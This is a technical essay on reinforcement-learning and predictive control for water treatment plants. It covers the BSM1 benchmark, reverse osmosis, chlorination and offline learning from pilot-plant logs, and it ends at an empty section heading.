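Water flows through two unaerated tanks of 1,000 cubic metres each, then three aerated tanks of 1,333 cubic metres each. In each tank the simulator tracks 13 quantities, including oxygen, ammonium, nitrate, several kinds of organic matter and two populations of bacteria. It divides the settler into ten layers and tracks eight quantities in each. The total of 145 quantities matches the number of differential equations in *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems*. The simulator simplifies the settler by leaving out biological reactions.

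The biology comes from Activated Sludge Model no. 1, a set of eight processes that cover how the bacteria grow, die and break down organic matter. The growth rate of the nitrifiers, which convert ammonium to nitrate, is

$$\rho = \mu_A\,\frac{S_{NH}}{K_{NH}+S_{NH}}\,\frac{S_O}{K_O+S_O}\,X_A$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the maximum growth rate (0.5 per day), $X_A$ is the amount of nitrifiers, and $S_{NH}$ and $S_O$ are the ammonium and oxygen concentrations. Each fraction equals one half when its concentration equals its constant $K$, which is 1 mg/L for ammonium and 0.4 mg/L for oxygen.

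Most of what an aeration agent can gain follows from this formula. Raising dissolved oxygen from 2 to 3 mg/L speeds up the nitrifiers by only 6%. But it shrinks the gap to saturation from 6 to 5 mg/L, so delivering the same amount of oxygen requires a 20% higher transfer coefficient. Lowering dissolved oxygen from 2 to 1 mg/L slows the nitrifiers by 14% and cuts the required coefficient by 14%. Lowering it is worthwhile when there is little ammonium to remove, but not during the morning peak.

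The internal recycle carries oxygen back to the unaerated tanks, where it slows denitrification. The denitrification rate contains the factor $0.2/(0.2+S_O)$, so an oxygen concentration $S_O$ of 0.2 mg/L halves the rate.

The growth constants correspond to about 15°C, so an agent trained on BSM1 never experiences a cold winter.

### Weather files and default controllers

BSM1 has three influent files, each with two weeks of flow and concentration data. The dry file has only daily and weekly patterns. The rain file adds a long wet spell in the second week, and the storm file adds two short, intense events. *LSTM-Based Neural Network Controllers as Drop-In Replacements for PI Controllers* (Adil and Vilanova, 2025) puts the rain on days 9 and 10 and the storms on days 8 and 11.

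The default control has two PI loops, the oxygen loop in the last tank and a nitrate loop in the second tank. The nitrate loop holds nitrate at 1 mg/L by varying the internal recycle between zero and 92,230 cubic metres a day, five times the average inflow. When nitrate falls below 1 mg/L, the denitrifiers are running short, so the pump returns more. The simulated nitrate sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L, half the setpoint.

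Everything else stays constant, including the waste flow and the return of sludge from the settler. Most importantly for judging savings, the third and fourth tanks receive air at a constant transfer coefficient of 10 per hour, so two of the three aerated tanks have no oxygen control in the standard baseline.

### How BSM1 scores a controller

The effluent quality index adds up the pollution that leaves the plant, with a weight for each type:

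$$EQ = \frac{1}{1000\,T}\int \left(2\,TSS + COD + 30\,N_{Kj} + 10\,S_{NO} + 2\,BOD_5\right) Q_e\,dt$$

$TSS$ is suspended solids, $COD$ and $BOD_5$ are two measures of organic matter, $N_{Kj}$ is ammonium plus organic nitrogen, $S_{NO}$ is nitrate, $Q_e$ is the effluent flow, and $T$ is the evaluation period in days. A lower index is better. Each gram of ammonium nitrogen has a weight of 30. If the plant converts it to nitrate, the weight falls to 10, and if the nitrate then leaves as nitrogen gas, the weight falls to zero. At the steady state that Alex and colleagues publish, with both default control loops switched off, nitrogen makes up nearly three quarters of the index.

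The operating cost index is

$$OCI = AE + PE + ME + 5\,SP + 3\,EC$$

where the first three terms are the daily energy for aeration, pumping and mixing in kilowatt-hours, $SP$ is the sludge for disposal in kilograms a day, and $EC$ is any carbon the plant buys to feed the denitrifiers. Applying the formulas to the same steady state gives the following breakdown.

| Item | Daily amount | Contribution to the index | Share |
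|---|---|---|---|
| Aeration | 3,341 kWh | 3,341 | 21% |
| Pumping | 388 kWh | 388 | 2% |
| Mixing | 240 kWh | 240 | 1% |
| Sludge disposal | 2,462 kg | 12,308 | 76% |
| Total | | 16,277 | 100% |

Sludge is the largest term in the index, so even a large energy saving has a small effect on the total. An agent that cut aeration and pumping energy by 14% would lower the total by about 3%. Readers therefore need to know which percentage a study quotes. An agent could also lower the sludge term by letting solids escape over the edge of the settler into the river, because the term counts only sludge that goes to disposal or builds up in the tanks. The escaped solids appear only in the effluent quality index.

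BSM1 also sets effluent limits of 4 mg/L for ammonium nitrogen, 18 for total nitrogen, 30 for suspended solids, 100 for COD and 10 for BOD. These apply to the flow-weighted average over a week, so a plant can comply even if its ammonium exceeds 4 mg/L for hours every day. Alex and colleagues therefore require users to report how many times the effluent crosses each limit and the percentage of time it spends above it. They also ask for the levels of ammonium, total nitrogen and solids that the effluent exceeds 5% of the time.

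### One training run from reset to evaluation

In *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, Croll, Ikuma, Ong and colleagues (2024) connected a commercial simulator running BSM1 to a standard Python library of learning algorithms. WRRF stands for water resource recovery facility, an industry name for a wastewater plant. The algorithm that did best, TD3, trains roughly as follows, with a 15-minute step used for illustration.

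1. The simulator runs for 100 days on constant average inflow, until the 145 quantities settle, and saves the result. Each training episode starts from this saved state.
2. The agent receives its observations and picks an oxygen setpoint for each aerated tank, with a little random noise added so that it keeps exploring. PI loops follow the setpoints while the simulator advances by 15 minutes.
3. The simulator works out what those 15 minutes cost. The agent receives minus that cost as its reward and stores the whole step in a memory.
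4. The agent draws a random batch of old steps from the memory and uses them to correct its critic. Every second correction or so, it also shifts its policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
5. After 14 simulated days, or 1,344 decisions, the plant resets and the next episode begins.
6. When training ends, the engineer freezes the policy, removes the exploration noise, runs the test weather and calculates both indices from the last seven days.

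TD3 is short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. The "twin" is a second critic. A policy that keeps looking for highly rated actions will find the ones its critic has overrated by mistake, so TD3 trains two critics and believes the more pessimistic one. The value it trains both critics towards is

$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the critics' estimates of the return from taking action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. "Delayed" refers to the policy changing less often than the critics, which gives their estimates time to improve.

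Studies that report using BSM1 can differ in the details of their protocol. Alex and colleagues prescribe two weeks of dry weather between the 100 days and the test file. Adil and Vilanova skip this period, so their plant may start the evaluation week in a slightly different condition.

A bigger worry is that the agent may memorise its training data. An agent that makes 50,000 training decisions on one influent file repeats the same fortnight 37 times. Even the sensor noise comes from a fixed file, because the benchmark's designers wanted repeatable results. That was sensible for PI controllers, which have only a handful of parameters to tune, but a neural network has thousands and can learn that a storm arrives on day 8.

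### What agents have achieved on BSM1

Croll and colleagues first published their comparison of four algorithms in 2023. Each agent chose the oxygen setpoint for the three aerated tanks, and the baseline was BSM1's default control. Two algorithms, PPO and deep Q-network (which picks from a fixed list of actions), produced no agent that met the effluent limits. The third, A2C, an actor-critic method that learns only from newly collected data, met the limits by jumping between very low and very high setpoints, which would wear out real blowers. BSM1 users are asked to report how much a controller moves its equipment, but the cost index leaves this out, so a reward built from the index does not penalize these jumps.

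TD3 met the limits with sensible actions and cut the total cost, which includes a charge for pollution as well as operating costs, by 1.8%. The agent's setpoints looked very similar to those of ammonia-based aeration control. I think this similarity reflects well on the agent, which learned a sound strategy that nobody had programmed, but it weakens the business case. A utility can already buy ammonia-based control, which would presumably deliver some of the 1.8% saving.

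With seven actions, TD3 cut the total cost by 8.1% and kept the effluent within its limits. When Croll and colleagues also gave the agent control of the waste flow, the saving rose to 11.5%, but the effluent broke the limits. Sludge disposal was the largest cost, so the agent almost stopped wasting sludge and incurred the pollution charge instead. Croll and colleagues suggest that the cost function may have undervalued pollution. The benchmark's time scale probably added to the problem, because its 14-day file covers only about one and a half sludge ages and part of the damage would occur after scoring ended.

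Without using reinforcement learning, Adil and Vilanova trained neural networks to copy the default PI loops, then used the copied oxygen controller in the third and fourth tanks as well, in place of the constant aeration. In storm weather, the operating cost index fell by 1.47% and the effluent quality index by 0.84%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.8%, because the two studies use different weather and different cost totals, but they suggest that much of the gain from controlling three tanks comes from having oxygen control there at all.

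*Intelligent Control of Wastewater Treatment Plants Based on Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aponte-Rengifo, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) also places an agent above the PI loops of the three aerated tanks, but trains it in two stages. The agent first learns to control ammonium and nitrate, then starts from that policy to learn the same task with aeration energy added, which reduces the data and time needed for the second stage. Oddly, the reward penalises the squared distance between the ammonium concentration and its legal limit, so if the limit is 4 mg/L, compliant water at 2 mg/L receives the same penalty as a breach at 6 mg/L.

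*Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning*, from Gdańsk University of Technology, describes a TD3 agent that sets the oxygen transfer coefficients directly rather than through a PI loop. Its developers tested it with two rewards in four weather scenarios, using sixteen measures. One reward covered aerobic conditions and total nitrogen, and the other added aeration energy. The developers report better energy efficiency and a lower cost index, but say that the agent's performance still needs work.

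Multi-agent designs split control of the plant among several learners. Aponte-Rengifo and colleagues cite an early example by Chen and colleagues that set dissolved oxygen and chemical dosing together and judged the result by life-cycle environmental measures. *A multi-agent AI reinforcement-based digital multi-solution for optimal operation* (2023) reports 25% less aeration energy and 7% better effluent quality for a full-scale plant under various influent conditions. Based on the breakdown in the table above, a 25% cut in aeration energy would lower BSM1's cost index by about 5%. In *Pollution-based integrated real-time control for urban drainage systems* (2025), Huang, Wang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation that joins the sewers, the treatment plants and the river that receives the water.

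### Reverse osmosis in two stages

In a two-stage reverse-osmosis plant, the salty water that the first set of membranes rejects becomes the feed for the second set. Higher pressure in the first stage produces more fresh water there, but leaves the second stage with less feed water, which is also saltier. A controller that optimises each stage separately will not account for this effect.

Novo, in *When the plant learns to run itself*, describes a 2025 study by Korean researchers that gave the problem to cooperating agents. They used two algorithms, VDN and QMIX, which both have to solve the same difficulty: the agents share one reward, so each has to work out its own part in it. VDN assumes that the value of a joint action is a sum of separate values, one per agent:

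$$Q_{total} = Q_1 + Q_2$$

If the joint value is the sum of the two agents' values, each agent can pick the action with its own highest value, and together these form the best joint action. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that must rise whenever either value rises. The agents can still choose their actions separately, but the function can represent more complicated interactions between the stages.

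The researchers trained the agents on a numerical model calibrated with records from an industrial plant. The agents met the production targets and used less energy per cubic metre than a single agent. This supports splitting the task between agents, but because the baseline was another learning agent, it doesn't show that they would beat a conventional controller.

In *Optimal operation of reverse osmosis desalination process with deep reinforcement learning methods*, Golabi, Erradi and colleagues (2024) used a cascade of two agents to minimise the daily cost of a simulated plant with a storage tank. Novo reports that one agent controlled pump pressure and the other chose setpoints based on the electricity price, and that after 1,000 training episodes the system tracked the required flow better than PID control. Novo also reports a study of membrane cleaning schedules by Shim and colleagues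 (2025), in which operating costs fell by 16% and operating time increased by 140%. A gain that large suggests the original schedule left a lot of room for improvement.

None of these agents ran a physical plant. By contrast, *Real-Time Energy Optimal Control of Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis Desalination* (2025) describes a model-based controller that its developers demonstrated in the field on the same kind of process. It minimises energy per cubic metre while accounting for pump efficiency and physical limits. A learning agent for two-stage desalination should be compared with this controller.

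### Chlorine in a pipe network

The chlorination study by Monsia, Francon and colleagues uses a simulated network with five stations where a controller can add chlorine. The controller receives chlorine readings from 17 points and flow readings from two pipes. Each simulation covers three days in five-minute steps, which gives 864 decisions. Incoming water carries 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L of chlorine and a varying amount of organic matter, which uses up chlorine. The simulator occasionally injects pathogens or organic matter somewhere in the network, and the controller has to respond without any direct warning.

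EPANET, the standard simulator for such networks, is too slow to test thousands of candidate controllers, so the team trained a neural network to imitate it, beginning with data from random injections. They then evolved controllers against the imitation by keeping the better networks, combining them and randomly changing their weights and connections. They retested the best controllers in EPANET and used the results as new training data for the imitation. Evolution will select controllers that exploit errors in the imitation, and the retest exposes those errors and helps to correct them.

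The team evolved the controllers to use little chlorine, keep concentrations even across the network, produce few readings outside the safe range, and dose smoothly. The team reports that the evolved controllers outperformed PPO.

That result warrants caution for several reasons. PPO maximises a single number, so someone has to fix the weights of the objectives before training, while evolution returns a range of compromises to choose from. PPO also did badly in the aeration study by Croll and colleagues, so it is not the strongest baseline. The paper mentions an MPC method for chlorine injection and a 2025 competition on the same task, whose successful entries ranged from simple rules to deep reinforcement learning. The evolution also didn't optimise infection risk, even though chlorine is added to reduce it. Because the contamination events are random, the team measured this risk only at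 the end.

### What a fair comparison needs

The baseline should be the best conventional controller the plant could reasonably have. BSM1's default loops were meant for checking that a user's simulation works, and they are easy to improve on. In storm weather, Adil and Vilanova's network, which imitates the oxygen loop, cut the squared tracking error by 85% compared with the original loop. This may be partly because the network also used the inflow as an input, which the PI loop did not. A fair baseline for an aeration agent would be well-tuned oxygen control in all three tanks, with ammonia-based control on top.

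Both controllers should also have the same sensors and the same equipment to adjust. Croll and colleagues' agent adjusted seven settings, while the default controller it was compared with adjusted two. Some of the agent's 8.1% gain may come from better constant values for the other five, which an engineer could find with an ordinary search and no learning. If an agent receives ammonium, inflow and the time of day, the conventional controller should be allowed to use them too, and the study should report any use of noise-free sensors.

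Training results depend partly on luck, because the network starts from random weights and explores at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five training runs with different random seeds save 6, 5, 3, −1 and −3%. The average saving is 2%, but a paper that shows only the best run will report 6%. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, trained each of their methods with five seeds. Repeated tests of one trained agent show how much its score varies with test conditions, but not how much results vary between training runs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026), which uses a simulator learned from plant data, reports average scores over 50 test episodes of 70.3 for TD3, 70.2 for SAC and 68.8 for PPO, against 61.0 for the proportional controller. The confidence intervals over those episodes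 separate all three agents from the proportional controller but not from one another.

Researchers should test an agent on weather it did not encounter in training. BSM1's three weather files are too few for this, and they share the same underlying dry-weather pattern. BSM2, the larger benchmark, supplies 609 days of inflow with seasonal temperatures, so a researcher can train on one part and test on another. Aponte-Rengifo and colleagues trained agents on BSM1 and tested them on BSM2, which has larger tanks as well as different weather. *Benchmarking of Control Strategies for Wastewater Treatment Plants*, by Gernaey, Jeppsson and colleagues, describes both benchmarks and a long-term version of BSM1 intended mainly for testing process monitoring.

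Finally, every saving needs its breaches beside it. Without them, the agent that stopped wasting sludge would rank first in its study, at 11.5%.

### Model predictive control or reinforcement learning

MPC takes limits as explicit constraints, whereas a standard learning agent is only penalised for breaking them. If the electricity price or the discharge permit changes, an engineer can edit the MPC objective for the next optimisation, but an agent may need retraining. MPC can also control large plants. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) applies it to BSM2, with 14 inputs to adjust, 27 measured outputs and 225 state variables.

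An agent trained in a simulator inherits the simulator's errors, so it has no obvious advantage over MPC in dealing with model error unless it keeps learning at the plant. Aponte-Rengifo and colleagues make the usual argument for model-free agents, which is that no mathematical model captures the biology of a real plant exactly, so a controller designed around one can fail in practice. But their agent learned entirely from BSM1, which is a mathematical model of a plant. "Model-free" means only that the algorithm doesn't use the model's equations to plan.

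Zhang and colleagues show how this dependence arises. They trained PPO to hold the water level in a pair of tanks, a task they admit a PID controller can do. PPO struggled, partly because random noise around an untrained policy rarely moves the level far enough for the agent to learn anything. They therefore started the agent from a crude PI controller, which pushed the level in the right direction. They also gave it the accumulated error as an observation, the same quantity that lets a PID loop remove a lasting offset. When the agent trained on a single model, it ignored that input because it could memorise the right pump setting for each target, and those settings were wrong on a different model. It learned to use the accumulated error only when each training episode used a new model drawn from a range of possible ones.

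That last remedy is the better argument for reinforcement learning, because an agent can train on hundreds of versions of a plant, with different growth rates and sensor errors, and learn a policy that works tolerably on all of them. MPC normally plans with one model at a time, and planning against many at once takes much more computation. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated pH-control problem in wastewater treatment. The agent performed well on this problem, which is so nonlinear that PID control does badly. Hernández-del-Olmo, Gaudioso and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Control by Reinforcement Learning for Wastewater Treatment Plants*, make the same criticism of PID control for biological treatment in general.

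The agent also computes its actions faster. An MPC controller that plans three oxygen setpoints at 15-minute intervals over the next 24 hours has to optimise 288 values each time it runs, subject to a nonlinear model, while a trained policy needs one pass through a small network. This advantage matters more for faster processes, because a wastewater plant can usually complete the optimisation in the 15 minutes available.

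The two methods also overlap, since MPC can use a learned model. *Machine learning modeling and model predictive control* describes a reverse-osmosis system in which a machine-learned model supplies the predictions and MPC makes the decisions. A utility that distrusts its mechanistic model could therefore use machine learning to build a better one and keep MPC.

Savings measured against BSM1's default loops don't show whether an agent performs better than MPC. A useful experiment would give both controllers the same sensors, forecasts and imperfect model, then run them on a simulated plant whose growth rates differ from the model's by amounts unknown to either controller's designer.

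## Learning from plant records when there is no simulator

Many plants have no simulator, and building one takes data and money that a small town may not have. But almost every plant keeps records of its sensor readings and its operators' settings. Researchers at the University of Alberta have studied how much a program can learn from such records at the Drayton Valley pilot plant. So far the records have been more useful for predicting the plant's behavior than for controlling it.

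### Many readings, few decisions

*GVFs in the real world* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a log that records 480 sensor channels every second. This produces over 31 million observations a year, but far fewer contain new information. The pH, turbidity and organic-carbon sensors update only every five minutes, so the log repeats each of their readings about 300 times. The coagulant dose changes at most about once a day, so a year of records contains no more than about 365 dosing choices. Two weeks at an unchanged dose add over a million observations but almost no evidence about any other dose.

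Even frequent actions can be uninformative if their timing doesn't vary. About 34 times a day, the pilot plant runs through a cycle of standby, 20 minutes of production, a backwash of a minute and a half, draining, and a short second production run. That makes over 12,000 backwashes a year, but they follow a strict schedule, so the records can't show what would happen if the plant filtered for 40 minutes before a backwash.

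The doses also depend on the condition of the river water. Liu explains that operators choose them with jar tests, treating samples of river water with different doses and picking the dose that leaves the clearest water. They then tend to add some extra as a buffer. High doses therefore mostly coincide with dirty water, and a model trained only on the dose and the filtered turbidity could wrongly predict that coagulant makes water cloudier. Including the river's turbidity helps, but it doesn't correct for anything the operator reacted to that no sensor recorded, such as a forecast of rain.

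The same reading can mean different things at different moments. The temperature of the filtered water falls on average from 14 to 10°C during production and climbs back to 14°C during a backwash, regardless of conditions in the river. Sensors also drift, or get dirty and damp, and their readings become noisy until an operator cleans the sensors. A model could mistake the effect of cleaning for a change in the water. Seasonal changes are larger. In 2021 the inlet temperature ranged from about 3°C in winter to 24.2°C in July, and a year of records contains only one spring melt, when the river water is hardest to treat.

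### Predicting a sensor with temporal-difference learning

Janjua and colleagues started with prediction because a controller has to anticipate the results of its actions, and because much of the engineering carries over. They used general value functions, which replace the reward in an ordinary value function with any signal that the plant measures. For a sensor reading $o$, the quantity to predict has the same form as the return:

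$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,o_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one reading per second, the next 100 seconds have about 63% of the total weight, and the weights of later readings shrink gradually toward zero. Multiplying $G_t$ by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average of future readings, which is easier to interpret. If a sensor stays at 0.5, for example, $G_t$ is 50 and the weighted average is 0.5.

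The predictor is a neural network that learns with the same temporal-difference update as a value function, using the sensor reading in place of the reward. As an invented example, suppose membrane pressure readings lie between 0 and 1 and the network predicts a total of 52. If the pressure a second later is 0.60 and the new prediction is 54, the update moves the first prediction part of the way toward 0.60 + 0.99 × 54 = 54.06.

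A conventional forecaster that predicts the single reading 100 steps ahead must store its inputs and wait 100 steps before it can check a forecast and learn from it. The wait grows with the horizon. The temporal-difference predictor learns at every step, whatever its horizon.

### Results on replayed records

For the main comparison, Janjua and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor on four days of data from November 2022 and tested them on the fifth. They dropped the channels that never changed, which left 185. Each network received those readings, a memory trace of each, and 14 inputs that tracked how far the plant was through its current operating mode.

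On all five sensors in the comparison, the general value functions had a lower error relative to the variance of their target. But the two methods predict different things, so their errors are not directly comparable, as Janjua and colleagues note. A weighted average of future readings is smoother than a single reading, so it is probably easier to predict. The experiment shows that a network can learn these predictions accurately on real plant data, but not that they would help a controller more than ordinary forecasts would. The predictor also had trouble with rare events. It predicted the rise in pressure from an early-morning membrane clean but got the shape of the rise wrong.

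Janjua and colleagues also tested whether a predictor should keep learning once it is in use. They trained two predictors on data from 1 to 23 November, chose the learning rate on the following week, and tested on 1 to 7 December, with one reading every ten seconds. One was frozen after training and the other kept updating. Both started far from the correct values, and only the one that kept updating closed the gap. A frozen predictor had done well in the one-day test, so the plant had presumably changed too much by December for the frozen predictor to remain accurate.

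The evidence is limited to plots for two sensors, inlet temperature and membrane pressure. It also leaves out an obvious middle option, a predictor that engineers retrain every night and check before use. Whether a controller should keep learning after approval is a harder question, because its mistakes affect the water. The horizon is also short for dosing, since at ten-second steps it covers about 17 minutes, while coagulant takes 30 minutes to show an effect in the filtered water.

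Above all, these experiments predicted the plant's behaviour and did not control it. Janjua and colleagues replayed recorded data in order, which is a fair substitute for live operation because the sensors would have shown the same values whatever the network predicted. Replay does not work for a controller, because a lower dose on Monday morning would have changed that afternoon's turbidity, and the log contains only what followed the operator's dose.

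### Why an offline agent overrates untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a policy from the log anyway. Many versions build on Q-learning, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$ by moving it towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The maximum covers every action available there, including actions that no operator ever took.

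Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators always dosed between 4 and 6 mL/min when the river was dirty. From the log, the network learns values of −20, −18 and −19 for doses of 4, 5 and 6 mL/min. Nobody tried a dose of zero in dirty water, but in the winter records it saved chemical and did no harm, so the network estimates its value in dirty water as −9. The true value is −60. Because −9 is the highest estimate, the agent plans to stop dosing when the plant needs coagulant most.

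An agent learning on the live plant would try the zero dose, get cloudy water and correct its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction. The update also passes the error back to earlier situations, where it distorts the values of actions that the log does cover. Liu, drawing on earlier research, attributes the problem to the combination of sparse data, networks that generalise wrongly, and estimates built on other estimates. Taking the maximum makes the error worse because it selects estimates that are too high. TD3's second critic is meant to reduce this overestimation.

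One remedy is to make the estimates conservative. Liu names conservative Q-learning as a possible way to use the plant's logs. In outline, it trains the network to minimise

$$\text{squared error} + \beta\left[\,\overline{Q}(\text{actions the agent prefers}) - \overline{Q}(\text{actions in the log})\,\right]$$

The first term is the usual error between $Q$ and its target, and the bars denote averages. The second term lowers the values of actions that the agent favours but that are missing from the log, and holds up the values of recorded actions. With a large enough $\beta$, the estimate of −9 falls below −18 and the agent doses 5 mL/min.

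Another remedy keeps the policy close to what operators did. A simple version picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{operator}})^2$$

If the operator's dose was 5 mL/min and $\lambda$ is 1, the zero dose scores −9 − 25 = −34, while 5 mL/min still scores −18, which is higher.

Both remedies give up some possible improvement. If operators routinely add a buffer to the jar-test dose, the log contains few examples of the lower doses that would save money, and a cautious agent has no grounds for choosing them. If $\beta$ or $\lambda$ is too high, the agent reproduces the operators' habits, and if it is too low, the agent acts on the bad guesses. Using off-policy evaluation to estimate the right value from the same log is limited by the same gaps in the data. Janjua and colleagues mention a team working on building cooling that avoided training on operator data because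 it covered too few actions.

Sometimes a plant could save electricity by running in conditions it has avoided. In *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station*, Filipe, Bessa and colleagues (2019) studied a station in Portugal whose controller keeps the tank level within 10% of 6 metres. At a higher level, the pumps lift the water a shorter distance and use less electricity. But at 7.2 metres the station has to divert some wastewater past part of the treatment, and at 8 metres the tank overflows.

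The log has nearly 471,000 observations from almost four years. Most of those above 6.6 metres probably come from periods of heavy inflow, when the pumps couldn't keep up, so they are a poor guide to holding 7 metres on a dry day. Filipe and colleagues trained models on the log and used them to generate artificial experience for a PPO agent. They report that the agent used 16.7% less electricity and had 97% fewer high-level alarms in a 90-day case study. Its training depended on how accurate the models were at levels the old controller was designed to avoid.

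### How errors build up in a learned simulator

A simulator learned from data takes the current readings and a proposed action and predicts the next readings. To simulate a whole day, it has to use its own predictions as inputs:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

Each step adds a small error and starts from readings that are already slightly wrong. In a simplified case where each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$, the total after $n$ steps is

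$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 mg/L of oxygen. If $L$ is 1.05, the error is 0.13 mg/L after 10 steps and 2.1 mg/L after 50, which is enough to make the simulation useless. If $L$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1 mg/L. A one-step test would not reveal this difference because both models are equally accurate one step ahead.

*Real-Time Control of A2O Process in Wastewater Treatment* (2024) describes an agent that learned inside such a simulator. A2O is a type of activated sludge treatment with anaerobic, anoxic and aerated stages. The plant is in western China and serves 820,000 people. The agent's developers had no water-quality measurements from inside the tanks, so they couldn't build a mechanistic model. Instead, they trained a neural network on seven days of hourly data, about 168 time steps, to predict the effluent one hour ahead from the previous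 ten hours. Training the agent for 100 rounds took about 12 minutes on a laptop processor.

The network accounted for more than 99.6% of the variance in the measurements, but this figure covers the whole week, including the hours used for training. The developers also chose the validation hours at random, so most fell close to training hours with similar readings, which made the test much easier than one on a later week would have been.

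Over four days from the same week, with the learned network simulating the plant, the agent lowered the average oxygen setpoint by about 2%, from 3.956 to 3.884 mg/L. Errors can build up over those 96 steps, and even a modest error could hide the effect of so small a change. The original setpoint is about twice the upper end of the usual range given by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so lowering a fixed setpoint might save far more than the agent did. But if the week included no hours near 2 mg/L, the network's predictions at that level would be unreliable.

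### Using a simulator only to choose settings

A learned simulator can be used just to choose an agent's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and network size, before training. A bad choice can stop the agent from learning at all. The engineer tests each candidate on the simulator, called a calibration model, and the agent then learns on the real plant with the best settings. This use requires less accuracy, because the simulator's absolute numbers can be wrong as long as it ranks the candidates correctly.

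Liu built a calibration model from a year of logs before the dosing experiments. The model takes the current readings and the agent's action as inputs.

1. Find the most similar moments in the log, comparing both the readings and the action.
2. Pick one at random, with closer matches more likely.
3. Return the readings and reward that followed that moment, and repeat from there.

If nothing in the log is close enough, the model ends the episode with a default reward, which has to be low. No reward in Liu's dosing task is above zero, so a default of zero would teach the agent to seek out situations that the log doesn't cover.

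Liu tried seven learning rates, from 0.1 to 0.00001, on the calibration model and used the best, 0.0001, on the pilot. The dosing agent gained nothing else from the logs. It started with random weights and an empty memory and learned live, so the study is not an example of offline reinforcement learning. When the agent failed to improve with three-second decisions, Liu suggested the lack of pre-training as one reason, along with the delay. The pilot trial tested only one learning rate in one run, so it can't show whether the rate chosen on the calibration model was a good one.

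Coblin and colleagues could make that check because they studied prediction, where replayed data can supply the right answer. They built four calibration models from one week of the pilot's data and had each one rank learning rates for a temporal-difference predictor of membrane pressure, river temperature and river turbidity. They then replayed later data that the models hadn't seen and found which rates actually worked best.

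Two of the models were neural networks trained to predict the next second. The other two worked like Liu's, using the three nearest neighbours in the log. One of these measured distance directly between readings. The other used a learned summary $\psi$, a list of 64 numbers for each moment, and measured

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \lVert \psi(x_i) - \psi(x_j) \rVert^2$$

Training $\psi$ pulls together moments that follow each other in time and pushes unrelated ones apart, so two moments count as close if the plant tends to move from one to the other.

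Coblin and colleagues ran each model for 30,000 steps, a little over eight hours of plant time. The neural networks tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps, or less than two minutes. The nearest-neighbour models produced realistic membrane pressure for the whole run, though they were less accurate on the other two sensors. They return only readings that the plant produced, so they can't drift to an impossible pressure, but they also can't simulate a condition that is missing from the log. They may still jump between moments that don't belong together.

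The collapse doesn't rule out neural simulators in general. These networks were fairly small, and at one second per step, a simulation needs a great many steps. With hourly steps, as in the Chinese study, 100 steps would cover about four days. Coblin and colleagues tried training the simpler network to predict several steps at once, but its long runs got worse.

Coblin and colleagues built each nearest-neighbour model five times, leaving out a different block of the data each time, and judged every learning rate by its worst rank among the five so that the result did not rely on one lucky model. A rate that came first four times and fifth once would lose to a rate that came second every time. Both nearest-neighbour models generally ranked the rates correctly, but the neural networks did badly. The plain distance worked better than the learned one for temperature and turbidity, even though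 the learned one gave more realistic pressure. They suggest this may be because they had tuned the learned summary for pressure. An engineer would therefore have to check the ranking for each sensor rather than rely on a realistic plot of one.

### One week, one month and three months later

A calibration model is useful only if it still works when the agent starts, which may be in another season. Coblin and colleagues built a larger nearest-neighbour model from a full year of records ending in March 2023, keeping one reading in ten. Building it took about ten hours on an ordinary processor. They compared it with the one-week model on data that began one week, one month and three months after the training period, in April, May and July 2023. These shorter runs had 3,000 steps each.

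They compared the simulated and real curves with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the curves in time to line them up before measuring the gap, so a backwash simulated two minutes late doesn't count as a complete miss. On one common version of the measure, the year-long model's temperature curves were 14% closer to the real ones than the one-week model's, but its turbidity curves were 26% further away. For pressure, the one-week model did better on three of the four versions. The year-long model produced a wider range of behaviour for pressure and temperature, but fifty times as much calendar time gave no clear overall gain. The published distances are averages over all three test periods, so they don't show how quickly either model went out of date.

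Another test concerned the learning rate for a predictor that had already trained on old records and would keep learning at the plant. Coblin and colleagues used the first six months of data to train the predictor and the other six to build the calibration model. On the replayed April data, small learning rates worked well for membrane pressure because the plant still resembled the training records. On data further from the training period, the smallest rates did worse because the predictor had more to relearn.

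The calibration model missed this pattern. It ranked rates between about 0.0001 and 0.00001 highest, a range that suits a plant that has changed somewhat, but its rankings didn't match those for the individual test periods. Starting the simulated runs from moments that resembled the target month made little difference, even though Coblin and colleagues chose those moments using readings from that month, which an engineer wouldn't have in advance. They suggest using the most recent readings instead.

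The data split may be part of the problem. If the data were split in half by date, the calibration model was trained on data from October to March, which included no summer and no full spring melt. A plant with several years of logs could assign whole years to each purpose.

Choosing settings for a controller would be even harder. In these tests the predictor took no actions, so the model only had to find past moments with similar readings. For control, it has to find moments that match both the state of the plant and the proposed dose. With at most 365 dosing choices a year, the records may not include a day when the river was as dirty as it is now and the dose was as low as the one proposed.

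Operators match the dose to the river, so more years of ordinary operation would add few days with an unusual dose for the river conditions. To get better records, a utility could have operators raise or lower the dose slightly on randomly chosen days, within the range they already consider safe, and record the reason for every other change. An agent might learn more about dosing from a few months of these records than from another 31 million observations of ordinary operation.

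## Working out what the controller must never do

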